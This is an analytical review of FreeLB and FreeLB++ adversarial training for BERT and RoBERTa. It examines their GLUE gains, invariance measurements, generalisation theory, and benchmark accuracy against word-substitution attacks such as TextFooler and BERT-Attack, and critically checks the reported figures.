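GLUE is a set of nine English tasks, and a model's overall score is its average across them. In September 2019, FreeLB raised the test score of BERT-base, the smaller of the original BERT models, from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with the higher score coming from an ensemble of seven FreeLB models for each task.

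BERT-base improved most on RTE, from 66.4 to 70.1, and on CoLA, from 52.1 to 54.5. These two tasks account for about two-thirds of the rise in the average score. The model gained 1.1 to 1.3 points on MNLI and QNLI and 0.1 on SST-2, but its accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times per task with different random seeds and scored it on the development sets, whose labels are public. The table gives medians, with standard deviations in brackets. STS-B rates how similar two sentences are, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same. The ordinary fine-tuning scores for the last three tasks come from RoBERTa's developers and have no standard deviations.

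| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.55 |
| RTE | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.52 |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.73 |
| STS-B | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.61 (0.1) | 0.4 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.60 (0.03) | 0.4 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 94.98 (0.2) | 0.3 |

The gains on CoLA and STS-B are more than twice the larger of the two standard deviations, and the gain on RTE is about 1.5 times the larger standard deviation. The gain on MRPC is about the size of the variation between seeds, and the gain on SST-2 is smaller.

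Fine-tuning results are known to vary between seeds. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that runs with almost the same training loss can differ noticeably in development score. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC had a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test error. The 15% of seeds with the best development scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so a small development gain on MRPC is weak evidence of improvement.

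The development scores probably also overstate FreeLB's benefit a little, because Zhu and colleagues report results for the best combination of radius, step size and number of steps on each task. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's CoLA score by 3.55 points on the development set but by 0.2 on the test set, although the test results came from ensembles, which may already have captured some of the same benefit.

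*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) estimated the smallest improvement over the best models of the time that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% probability. The thresholds were 1.62 points for MRPC, 1.23 for RTE, 1.02 for SST-2, 0.67 for MNLI and 0.55 for QNLI. BERT-base's gains on RTE, MNLI and QNLI exceed the thresholds for those tasks. The thresholds should be somewhat higher for BERT-base, since weaker models tend to disagree on more examples, but these three gains are probably real.

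The gains on question answering are smaller. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy questions and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the hard ones. With extra training on related datasets, the FreeLB-trained model reached 85.44% and 67.75%, the best results at the time.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, FreeLB reached 78.81% accuracy on the development set, compared with 77.56% for the baseline that Zhu and colleagues trained and 78.43% for the published baseline. The highest development and test scores they report came from different models. The model that did best on the development set scored 71.84% on the test set, slightly below the published baseline's 72.1%.

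Later experiments found that the benefit depends on the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, applied FreeLB to BERT-base and saw MNLI rise from 84.3 to 85.5 and QQP from 71.6 to 73.1. But on RACE, a reading comprehension test, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 62.8%. Across RACE and four other tasks, including dialogue and commonsense reasoning, the FreeLB scores average 56.0, compared with 56.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. (The paper prints FreeLB's average as 56.4, which its own figures don't support.)

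### How far the loss can rise around a text

To test whether FreeLB makes models more invariant, Zhu and colleagues used the embedding-space robustness measure introduced earlier, which is the largest loss increase found in 2,000 PGD steps. They measured this on 227 correctly classified texts for RTE, 850 for CoLA and 355 for MRPC.

They also chose a separate radius for each text, starting slightly above the training radius and reducing it until one model, the reference, still gave the right label after the 2,000 steps. This favours the reference model, so they did the measurement twice, once with the FreeLB model as the reference and once with the PGD model. The table shows the results with FreeLB as the reference.

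| Task | Training | Median clean loss | Median largest increase (standard deviation) | Implied fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 0.00045 | 0.00051 (1.51) | 0.76 |
| RTE | PGD | 0.00062 | 0.00047 (1.01) | 0.56 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 0.00041 | 0.00030 (0.16) | 0.55 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 0.00052 | 0.00061 (1.31) | 0.78 |
| CoLA | PGD | 0.04361 | 0.01282 (0.13) | 0.26 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 0.00072 | 0.00014 (0.14) | 0.18 |
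| MRPC | Ordinary | 0.0019 | 0.0102 (0.93) | 1.86 |
| MRPC | PGD | 0.0054 | 0.0057 (0.32) | 0.72 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 0.0027 | 0.0036 (0.17) | 0.85 |

FreeLB has the smallest median increase with either reference model. The standard deviations are up to several thousand times the medians, because the loss barely changes for most texts and rises sharply for a few.

Those jumps depend heavily on which model set the radii. With PGD as the reference on RTE, the standard deviation for FreeLB rises from 0.16 to 1.11, while the one for PGD falls from 1.01 to 0.18. The radii are set so that the reference model still predicts the right label, which means its loss on these two-label tasks cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The other models can predict the wrong label, so their loss can be much higher. The standard deviations are therefore not evidence that FreeLB prevents large failures better than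 PGD does.

Much of PGD's unusually large increase on CoLA comes from the PGD model's high clean loss, which was 84 times that of the ordinary model. With two labels, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct label. When the loss is small, it is close to e^(−m), so a perturbation that lowers the margin by c multiplies the loss by about e^c. The same fall in margin therefore adds far more to a loss that is already high.

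The last column of the table uses this relation to convert the median losses into a fall in margin. The conversion is rough because the two medians may come from different texts. By this measure, PGD made the CoLA model about three times as stable as ordinary training did. FreeLB and PGD are almost equal on RTE, FreeLB is ahead on CoLA, and PGD is ahead on MRPC. Both methods clearly make models more invariant than ordinary training does, but the claim that FreeLB does this more than PGD depends on using the loss to measure invariance.

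More invariance also didn't always raise accuracy, since both methods slightly lowered the measured models' clean score on MRPC. The invariance measurements all used shifted embeddings, so they don't show how the models would respond to an attack with real words.

### From invariance to generalisation

Zhu and colleagues cite two theorems to connect invariance with accuracy on new text. The √T result mentioned earlier comes from Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*. They bound the gap between training error and expected error on new data for a classifier with c classes and m training examples:

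$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\cdot c\cdot\mathcal N(\mathcal X,\gamma/2)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/p)}{m}}$$

Here γ is the margin by which the classifier separates the training examples, and N(𝒳, γ/2) is the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − p. Suppose the inputs consist of T transformed versions of a smaller set, such as every digit in T rotations. If the classifier gives the same output for all T versions of an input, the balls need to cover only the smaller set. This can reduce the number of balls by a factor of T and the main term of the bound by a factor of √T.

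This saving arises only if the transformed versions of an input lie more than γ apart. Otherwise one ball covers several versions, and invariance brings no advantage. FreeLB deliberately keeps its perturbations small. On CoLA, the three perturbed copies of a sentence are separated by at most two ascent steps of 0.025, or 0.05 in total. If training succeeds, the margin γ should be larger than 0.05, so the saving mostly disappears.

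The theorem also assumes exact invariance to a fixed set of transformations and a network that never stretches small distances. FreeLB guarantees neither, and its perturbations change with every text and every weight update.

The other theorem comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. They call a learning method robust if the space of possible examples can be divided into C cells, fixed in advance, such that the loss on any new example differs by at most η from the loss on a training example in the same cell. If the loss never exceeds M and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − p,

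$$\text{gap}\le\eta+M\sqrt{\frac{2C\ln 2+2\ln(1/p)}{n}}$$

Adversarial training plausibly reduces η, but the bound also depends on the number of cells, C. For CoLA, which has about 8,500 training sentences, and a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative once C passes about 6,100. To guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points, C would have to be about 61 or less. Even if all sentences lay on a flat disc, covering it with discs of 1% of its radius would take at least 10,000 of them, and real embeddings have thousands of dimensions. The bound therefore cannot predict a gain of one to three points.

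Newer bounds depend less on C. Those in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) depend on the training sample and are exponentially tighter than earlier ones on common datasets. However, *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model can generalise well without coming from a robust learning method.

Even a tighter bound would not complete the argument. FreeLB keeps the loss low within a small distance of each training text, but a new text usually differs from all of them in many words and probably lies far beyond that distance. Training may also smooth the model farther from the training texts, but neither theorem shows this.

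Image classifiers are the clearest evidence that local invariance is not enough to raise clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* classified 100% of its training images correctly, both with and without attacks, so it was largely invariant around its training examples. Yet it did worse on new images than the ordinary network.

### Why text might differ from images

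Perturbation size may explain part of the contrast. In experiments on images, *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) found that clean accuracy stayed fairly stable at small perturbation radii and fell at larger ones.

Text models also lose accuracy when the radius is too large. Cohen, Simai and Shaham tested this in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), using a single ascent step under the maximum norm. They fine-tuned BERT-base with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They trained on 1,000 examples from Banking77, a dataset of customer questions labeled by intent. Accuracy rose from 66.4% without perturbations to 72.9% with a radius of 0.0001, but fell to 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01.

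Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, suggest that text benefits from adversarial training because it is discrete. People do write misspelled words, but slightly altered pixel patterns rarely occur in practice. They translated images into sequences from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements and perturbed those sequences. The clean accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier rose from 76.13% to 76.52%.

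Some results with real words fit this idea. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), training on word substitutions raised clean accuracy in all but two cases, although substitutes proposed by a language model tended to lower it. But the idea cannot explain FreeLB, whose perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any possible text. The contrast between text and images doesn't always hold either, since *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* raised clean accuracy on images by normalising clean and adversarial examples separately.

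Another possibility is that perturbations act as a regulariser and help most when training data are scarce. Cohen and colleagues found that their method raised LoRA's accuracy on Banking77 by only 0.2 points with all the training data but by 7.0 points with 5% of it. Part of the 7.0-point gain may reflect LoRA's slow training, because ordinary LoRA reached 36.3% with 5% of the data, while another method that trains few weights reached 58.7%. With DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, on a small subset of Banking77, their method raised accuracy by 23.6 points for LoRA but only 1.3 for full fine-tuning, which Zhu and colleagues used to test FreeLB. Scarce data also don't explain why FreeLB helped much more on RTE than on MRPC, since both training sets are small.

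Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training helps when the perturbations disturb the encoder, the part that turns embeddings into a representation of each word in context, and not just the classifier on top of it. Early in training, perturbations changed the encoder's output much more on SST-2 and MNLI, where accuracy rose, than on the commonsense test HellaSwag, where PGD lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. But when they aimed the perturbations only at the encoder, accuracy on MNLI fell to 83.5%, below the 84.3% of ordinary fine-tuning, so disturbing the encoder is not enough by itself. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) instead attribute the improvement to neurons becoming more specialised in particular parts of speech, but they show only a correlation.

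It is also uncertain how much the direction of the perturbation matters. Cohen and colleagues argue for using the gradient because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to it. For 40 tokens with 768 entries each, a random shift typically changes the loss about 1/175 as much as a shift of the same length along the gradient, if the loss is roughly linear. This explains why random noise is a weaker attack, but not why a stronger attack should improve accuracy on clean text.

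Adversarial perturbations raised accuracy more than random ones in some experiments but not in others. On MNLI, Wu and colleagues got 84.1% with random perturbations and 85.2% with adversarial ones. On a test of commonsense explanations, both gave 64.9%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues trained Llama models on 200 examples of two question-answering tasks. On TweetQA, which asks about social media posts, FreeLB scored 76.57 and random noise 69.34, compared with 68.09 for ordinary training. On SQuAD, which asks about encyclopedia passages, random noise raised the score from 58.92 to 59.72, while FreeLB lowered it to 57.00.

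## What a larger radius and more steps do: FreeLB++

Zhu and colleagues chose FreeLB's radii and step counts for clean accuracy, and many researchers came to believe that adversarial training in embedding space did little against word-substitution attacks. In 2021, Li and colleagues found that this training defends much better if the search for a perturbation goes further from the original text. They called the changed version FreeLB++ and compared it with ten other defences.

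### A benchmark with common limits

Li and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with each defence on two datasets. AGNEWS contains short news items, averaging 44 words, which the classifier sorts by topic. IMDB contains film reviews, which average 208 words by the paper's count.

They attacked every classifier with three programs. Besides TextFooler, they used BERT-Attack, a similar greedy search that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context, and TextBugger, which combines word replacements with misspellings.

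The limit on changed words allows about 13 changes in an average news item and 20 in an average review. An attacker may query the classifier up to 50 times per word, or about 2,200 times for a news item. The altered text must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Li and colleagues set the limits on synonyms and changed words by relaxing each one until relaxing it further made the attacks little more effective.

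Defenders could not see the attackers' synonym list. Methods that need such a list had to build their own from different word vectors. The two lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT (a variant of FreeLB with separate limits for each token) use no synonyms.

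Some defences run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results. Li and colleagues had these methods average the copies' scores instead of counting votes. With votes, the combined score hardly changes until the predicted label does, so a greedy attack gets little information about which word changes help. SAFER, which makes its copies by swapping in random synonyms, kept 78.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AGNEWS with voting but only 31.8% with averaging.

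### How the number of steps limits the search

FreeLB++ leaves out FreeLB's projection and runs many more ascent steps, 30 on AGNEWS and 10 on IMDB. Like FreeLB, it averages the weight gradients from all the passes and updates the weights once.

Without projection, each step simply adds a vector of length α to the perturbation. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\|\delta_{t-1}\|+\alpha\le\|\delta_{t-2}\|+2\alpha\le\dots\le\|\delta_0\|+t\alpha$$

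Li and colleagues start the search from zero, which makes the bound tα. The number of steps, rather than the radius, therefore limits the size of the perturbation. If the search starts from random noise, as in the original FreeLB, the length of that noise adds to the bound.

After t steps, the perturbation reaches length tα only if every gradient points the same way. If each step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the length is α√t, which after 30 steps is about 5.5α instead of 30α. FreeLB also never trains on the result of its last step, so a 30-step run trains on perturbations no longer than 29α plus the length of the starting noise.

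The bound also implies that projection has no effect when ε is at least the total distance the search can cover, so removing the projection is equivalent to setting a very large radius.

### Results under three attacks

The tables show the accuracy of the embedding-space methods and the strongest competing methods. Adversarial data augmentation adds texts produced by an attack to the training data. RanMASK averages the classifier's scores over copies of the text with randomly masked words.

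| AGNEWS | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

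| IMDB | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| Data augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

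The original FreeLB already made BERT more robust to attacks, and FreeLB++ gained another 16 to 23 points in five of the six comparisons. FreeLB++ did not lose clean accuracy, whereas RanMASK did on AGNEWS.

The exception is BERT-Attack on AGNEWS, where FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, below FreeLB's 43.9%. Each accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 texts, so its standard error is about 1.5 points and the 2.1-point gap could be chance. But six of the ten other defences scored higher than FreeLB++ in this test, and RanMASK beat it by 7.7 points.

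On IMDB, FreeLB++ leads SAFER by 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues write that it wins by a large margin under all attacks, but the 1.4-point lead is within the sampling error. On AGNEWS, they report a 13.6-point lead over the previous best method under TextFooler, measured against RanMASK. Data augmentation did slightly better than RanMASK in their table, and FreeLB++ leads it by 12.9 points, though data augmentation has the advantage of knowing the attack in advance.

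### Varying the radius

Li and colleagues then trained on AGNEWS with different radii. The last row for each method shows the result without projection.

| Training | ε | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| PGD | none | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
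| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| FreeLB | none | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The results are identical for ε = 1 and for no limit, which fits the tα bound if the search never reached a distance of 1 from the original text.

Li and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise with the radius. Accuracy under TextFooler was higher with larger radii, but under BERT-Attack, FreeLB did best with the smallest radius. FreeLB's clean accuracy on AGNEWS went from 95.4% to 95.5% and then fell to 94.9% as the radius grew. The test set has 7,600 items, which makes the standard error about 0.25 points, so the drop is small but may be real.

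One of the printed PGD figures must also be wrong. Accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy on the attacked texts multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For PGD with ε = 1, Li and colleagues report a TextFooler success rate of 55.3% and an accuracy under attack of 45.2%, which together would require a clean accuracy of 101%. An accuracy of 42.5% would fit, so two digits may have been swapped. In that case, PGD already reached its highest accuracy under TextFooler at ε = 0.1.

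The table also suggests that the FreeLB baseline was weaker than it needed to be. In the main comparison, FreeLB scored 31.6% under TextFooler and 43.9% under BERT-Attack, close to the results for ε = 0.01 and not to those for larger radii. Li and colleagues call 0.01 a typical radius and cite the FreeLB paper, but that paper used 0.01 only for WNLI, a small pronoun-resolution task, and 0.15 to 0.6 for the other eight GLUE tasks. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses the FreeLB paper's larger radii, 0.15 to 0.6, to train its FreeLB baseline.

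With a radius in that range, FreeLB would probably have scored between the 36.1% it reached with ε = 0.1 and the 45.8% it reached with ε = 1. That would reduce FreeLB++'s gain under TextFooler from about 20 points to between 6 and 15. The estimate is rough because Zhu and colleagues tuned their radii for RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings may have a different scale from BERT's.

### Whether projection mattered in the original FreeLB

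If FreeLB's usual radii were not small, removing the projection may not have been the important change. Projection has an effect only if the search can move beyond the radius ε from its random start, which is typically 0.58ε from the original text.

For SST-2, Zhu and colleagues used ε = 0.6, α = 0.1 and two steps. The search starts at a distance of about 0.35. Even if both steps pointed straight outwards, it would reach only 0.55, which is still below ε, so projection would have no effect.

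The table extends this calculation to the eight main GLUE tasks. It covers only the perturbations that FreeLB trains on, so it leaves out the result of the last step. The "longest" column assumes that every step points directly away from the original text. The "likely" column assumes that all the steps point in the same direction and that this direction is perpendicular to the starting noise, as two directions in a high-dimensional space usually are.

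| Task | ε | α | K | Start | Longest | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.20 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.115 | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| QNLI | 0.15 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.087 | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| QQP | 0.45 | 0.150 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| SST-2 | 0.60 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.346 | 0.446 | 0.361 |
| RTE | 0.15 | 0.030 | 3 | 0.087 | 0.147 | 0.105 |
| MRPC | 0.40 | 0.040 | 3 | 0.231 | 0.311 | 0.244 |
| CoLA | 0.20 | 0.025 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.165 | 0.126 |
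| STS-B | 0.30 | 0.100 | 3 | 0.173 | 0.373 | 0.265 |

On five of the tasks, projection cannot affect training from a typical start. It could affect training on MNLI if the steps pointed within about 44 degrees of straight outwards, and on QNLI and STS-B if they pointed within about 73 degrees. Steps nearly perpendicular to the starting noise stay inside the radius on all three. With these settings, FreeLB without projection would be practically the same method, apart from the need to choose the size of the starting noise separately.

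FreeLB++ therefore mainly adds a longer search. On SST-2, the original FreeLB trains on perturbations that consist of 0.35 of random noise and at most 0.1 of movement along the gradient. Across the eight tasks, the gradient part is never longer than 0.2. Thirty steps can make it much longer, but this requires removing the projection or increasing the radius.

The resulting perturbations don't have to be larger than FreeLB's. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (2022), Zhu, Gu and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.01 to 0.02 in 30-step searches. The tα bound limits these searches to a distance of 0.3 to 0.6 from their start, about the range of FreeLB's original radii. But nearly all of that movement follows the gradient, whereas FreeLB's perturbations are mostly noise.

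### How many steps help

In Li and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both FreeLB++ and PGD without projection. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. Beyond those points, more steps lowered both accuracies.

FreeLB++ probably tolerates more steps than PGD because it averages over every point in its search, while PGD trains only on the end point. If every step points the same way from zero, the training points in a 30-step FreeLB++ search lie at an average distance of 14.5α from the original text, while PGD's end point is at 10α after only 10 steps. The nearer points in FreeLB++'s average also keep some of the training close to ordinary text.

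Using 30 steps on AGNEWS therefore favours security over clean accuracy, and it takes about 30 passes per batch. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on separate development data, so they didn't simply report the best of many test scores.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10, 30 and 50 steps on IMDB and SST-2. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, and attackers could change up to 15% of the words, or about two per sentence. BAE, their third attack, also uses a language model to propose substitutes.

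| SST-2 | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.4 | 32.8 | 38.5 | 39.8 |
| TAVAT | 92.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 42.7 |
| FreeLB | 93.1 | 42.7 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.3 | 41.9 | 46.1 | 44.2 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 42.9 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 44.6 |

| IMDB | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
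| Ordinary BERT | 91.2 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| TAVAT | 91.5 | 37.8 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| FreeLB | 91.3 | 34.6 | 42.9 | 37.6 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 92.1 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 92.3 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 48.3 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.3 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 48.2 |

On IMDB, increasing the search from 10 to 30 steps added 7 to 10 points, while 50 steps did no harm but added almost nothing more. On SST-2, the original FreeLB did at least as well as FreeLB++ against two of the three attacks, however many steps FreeLB++ took. The fall in clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.0% at 50 steps is about 12 of the 872 sentences, so it is weak evidence that too many steps hurt.

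The texts in the two datasets differ in length, which may explain part of the contrast. A perturbation of a given size moves each embedding much less in a 200-word review than in a 17-word sentence, so a long text needs more steps at the same step size.

### Why too many steps can hurt

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the training data. A short search explores too little of the space around a text, but a very long one can produce embeddings that no longer resemble the original. The model then trains on inputs unlike any it will receive in use.

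*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which studies images, gives a more specific reason. Strong perturbations push training examples across the decision boundary, the dividing line between the classes, so perturbed examples of different classes end up mixed together and the model has to separate them. The paper calls this problem "cross-over mixture". Its remedy, friendly adversarial training, stops the search soon after the model misclassifies the example. This also takes fewer passes, and the search runs longer as the model becomes more robust.

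Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested the effect of crossing the boundary by substituting real words. They ran a word-substitution attack on the SST-2 training sentences and trained a new model only on the altered sentences, with their original labels. The new model classified nearly all of the altered sentences correctly, but only about 15% of the clean test sentences. They then restored the last word that the attack had changed in each sentence, which made the attacked model's answer correct again. A model trained on these "friendly" sentences reached about 93% accuracy on the clean test set.

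The 15% accuracy is well below the 50% that guessing would give on a two-label task, so the model had learned a rule that usually gives the wrong answer on ordinary text. This is plausibly because the attack picks words that BERT associates with the wrong label, and training with the original label reverses those associations.

The experiment changed words rather than embeddings, and it is more extreme than FreeLB++, which still trains on many embeddings near the original text. Still, the experiment shows that a small change can matter a great deal if it moves an example across the boundary, so counting steps or measuring distance may be a poor way to decide when to stop.

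To reduce the number of steps, Zhu, Gu and colleagues proposed geometry-aware adversarial training (GAT). It computes the friendly sentences once, before training, then adds them to the original training data and perturbs the embeddings of both. The friendly sentences already lie close to the boundary, so a few steps should be enough.

With one ascent step, GAT scored 45.8% under TextFooler on SST-2, about the same as FreeLB++ with 30 steps, and 58.3% on IMDB, where FreeLB++ scored 49.8%. With 30 steps, GAT reached 52.5% on SST-2 and 59.0% on IMDB. Clean accuracy depended on whether the added sentences crossed the boundary. On SST-2, a 30-step search gave 92.7% with friendly sentences and 90.9% with ordinary adversarial ones.

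GAT has an advantage over FreeLB++ in these comparisons because its extra sentences come from a word-substitution attack, and training on them exposes the model to likely substitutes. The friendly sentences lie near the original model's boundary, which moves during training. Zhu, Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the embedding search at the boundary as future work.

### Step size and the direction of the search

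Wu and colleagues found that FreeLB is sensitive to the size of its steps as well as their number. They fixed ε at 0.1 and used one or two steps. On the commonsense test HellaSwag, FreeLB scored 36.6% with a step size α of 0.1 and 39.8% with α = 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 39.4%.

In the better setting, FreeLB hardly searches for adversarial perturbations, because a step of 0.001 barely changes the starting noise, which has a typical length of 0.058 at this radius. On this task, FreeLB did best when its perturbations were close to random noise, and a real search made the model worse.

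Wu and colleagues blame the direction of the search, which they think disturbs the encoder too little. Their method, CreAT (contextualized representation-adversarial training), looks for a perturbation that raises the loss and also changes the encoder's output:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\cos\big(h_\theta(X),h_\theta(X+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

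Here h is the encoder's output, and τ sets how much the search should change it. With τ = 0, the search is ordinary PGD. After the search, training updates the weights using an equal mix of the clean and perturbed losses.

CreAT used α = 0.1 on every task. Across five tasks including HellaSwag, it averaged 58.3, compared with 56.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the reading test RACE, where FreeLB had lowered BERT's accuracy, CreAT raised it from 65.3% to 68.0%. The same step size can evidently help or hurt depending on the direction of the search, so a step count that works for FreeLB++ on news topics may not work elsewhere.

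### Larger perturbations and real word swaps

FreeLB++ may succeed because its larger region includes the word swaps that attackers make, but the distances between embeddings leave this uncertain.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that maximum-norm perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap in BERT-tiny, which implies a distance of about 0.03. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128 entries, so if the entry-by-entry differences between two embeddings are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.12. The limit for an average news item is thirteen swaps, which at this size would move the text by about 0.12 × √13, or 0.43. A radius of 1 would cover all thirteen, while a radius of 0.1 might not cover even one.

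However, BERT-tiny is much smaller than the model Li and colleagues trained. The nearest token also may not be a synonym, and real substitutes may be much further away.

Still, training can protect against swaps that lie outside the ball. Let m be the classifier's margin on the clean text and G the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the embeddings. If the model is roughly linear, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by εG. A set of swaps that moves the embeddings by a total distance D lowers it by cDG, where c is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the worst direction. A model that withstands every perturbation in the ball has a margin greater than εG, so it also withstands any set of swaps for which

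$$c\,D\le\epsilon$$

With ε = 0.5, the model would withstand swaps with a total distance of 1.5 as long as c is no more than one-third. A swap can only move an embedding to the position of another word, so it will rarely line up well with the worst direction. But an attacker chooses the most harmful swaps available, which raises c, and the linear approximation is less reliable over such distances. Still, under this approximation, a larger radius can help even if attackers' texts stay outside it.

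### Later tests and stronger attacks

Zhu, Gu and colleagues also tried two attacks that search through combinations of word swaps instead of choosing one swap at a time. On SST-2, FreeLB++ with 50 steps kept 38.4% accuracy under an attack based on particle swarm optimisation, compared with 27.8% for FreeLB and 23.9% for ordinary BERT. Under a fast genetic algorithm, the figures were 49.2%, 42.9% and 39.2%. The extra steps helped more against these attacks than against the greedy ones on the same dataset.

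An attacker with access to the model's weights can succeed more often. *TextGrad* (2022) represents the choice of which words to replace, and with what, as probabilities, improves them by following the gradient, and then samples words from them. Against ordinary BERT on SST-2, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for TextFooler. Its targets included models trained with PGD and FreeLB without the norm limit, and it describes adversarial training in embedding space as ineffective against attacks this strong. Li and colleagues' benchmark can't test this claim because its attacks use only the classifier's output.

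FreeLB++ has also proved hard to transfer to other models. *GenFighter* (2024) reports that the performance of FreeLB++ dropped markedly on AGNEWS and SST-2, especially with RoBERTa, and omits it from the RoBERTa comparisons on those datasets. The number of steps that suits BERT may perturb RoBERTa's embeddings too much.

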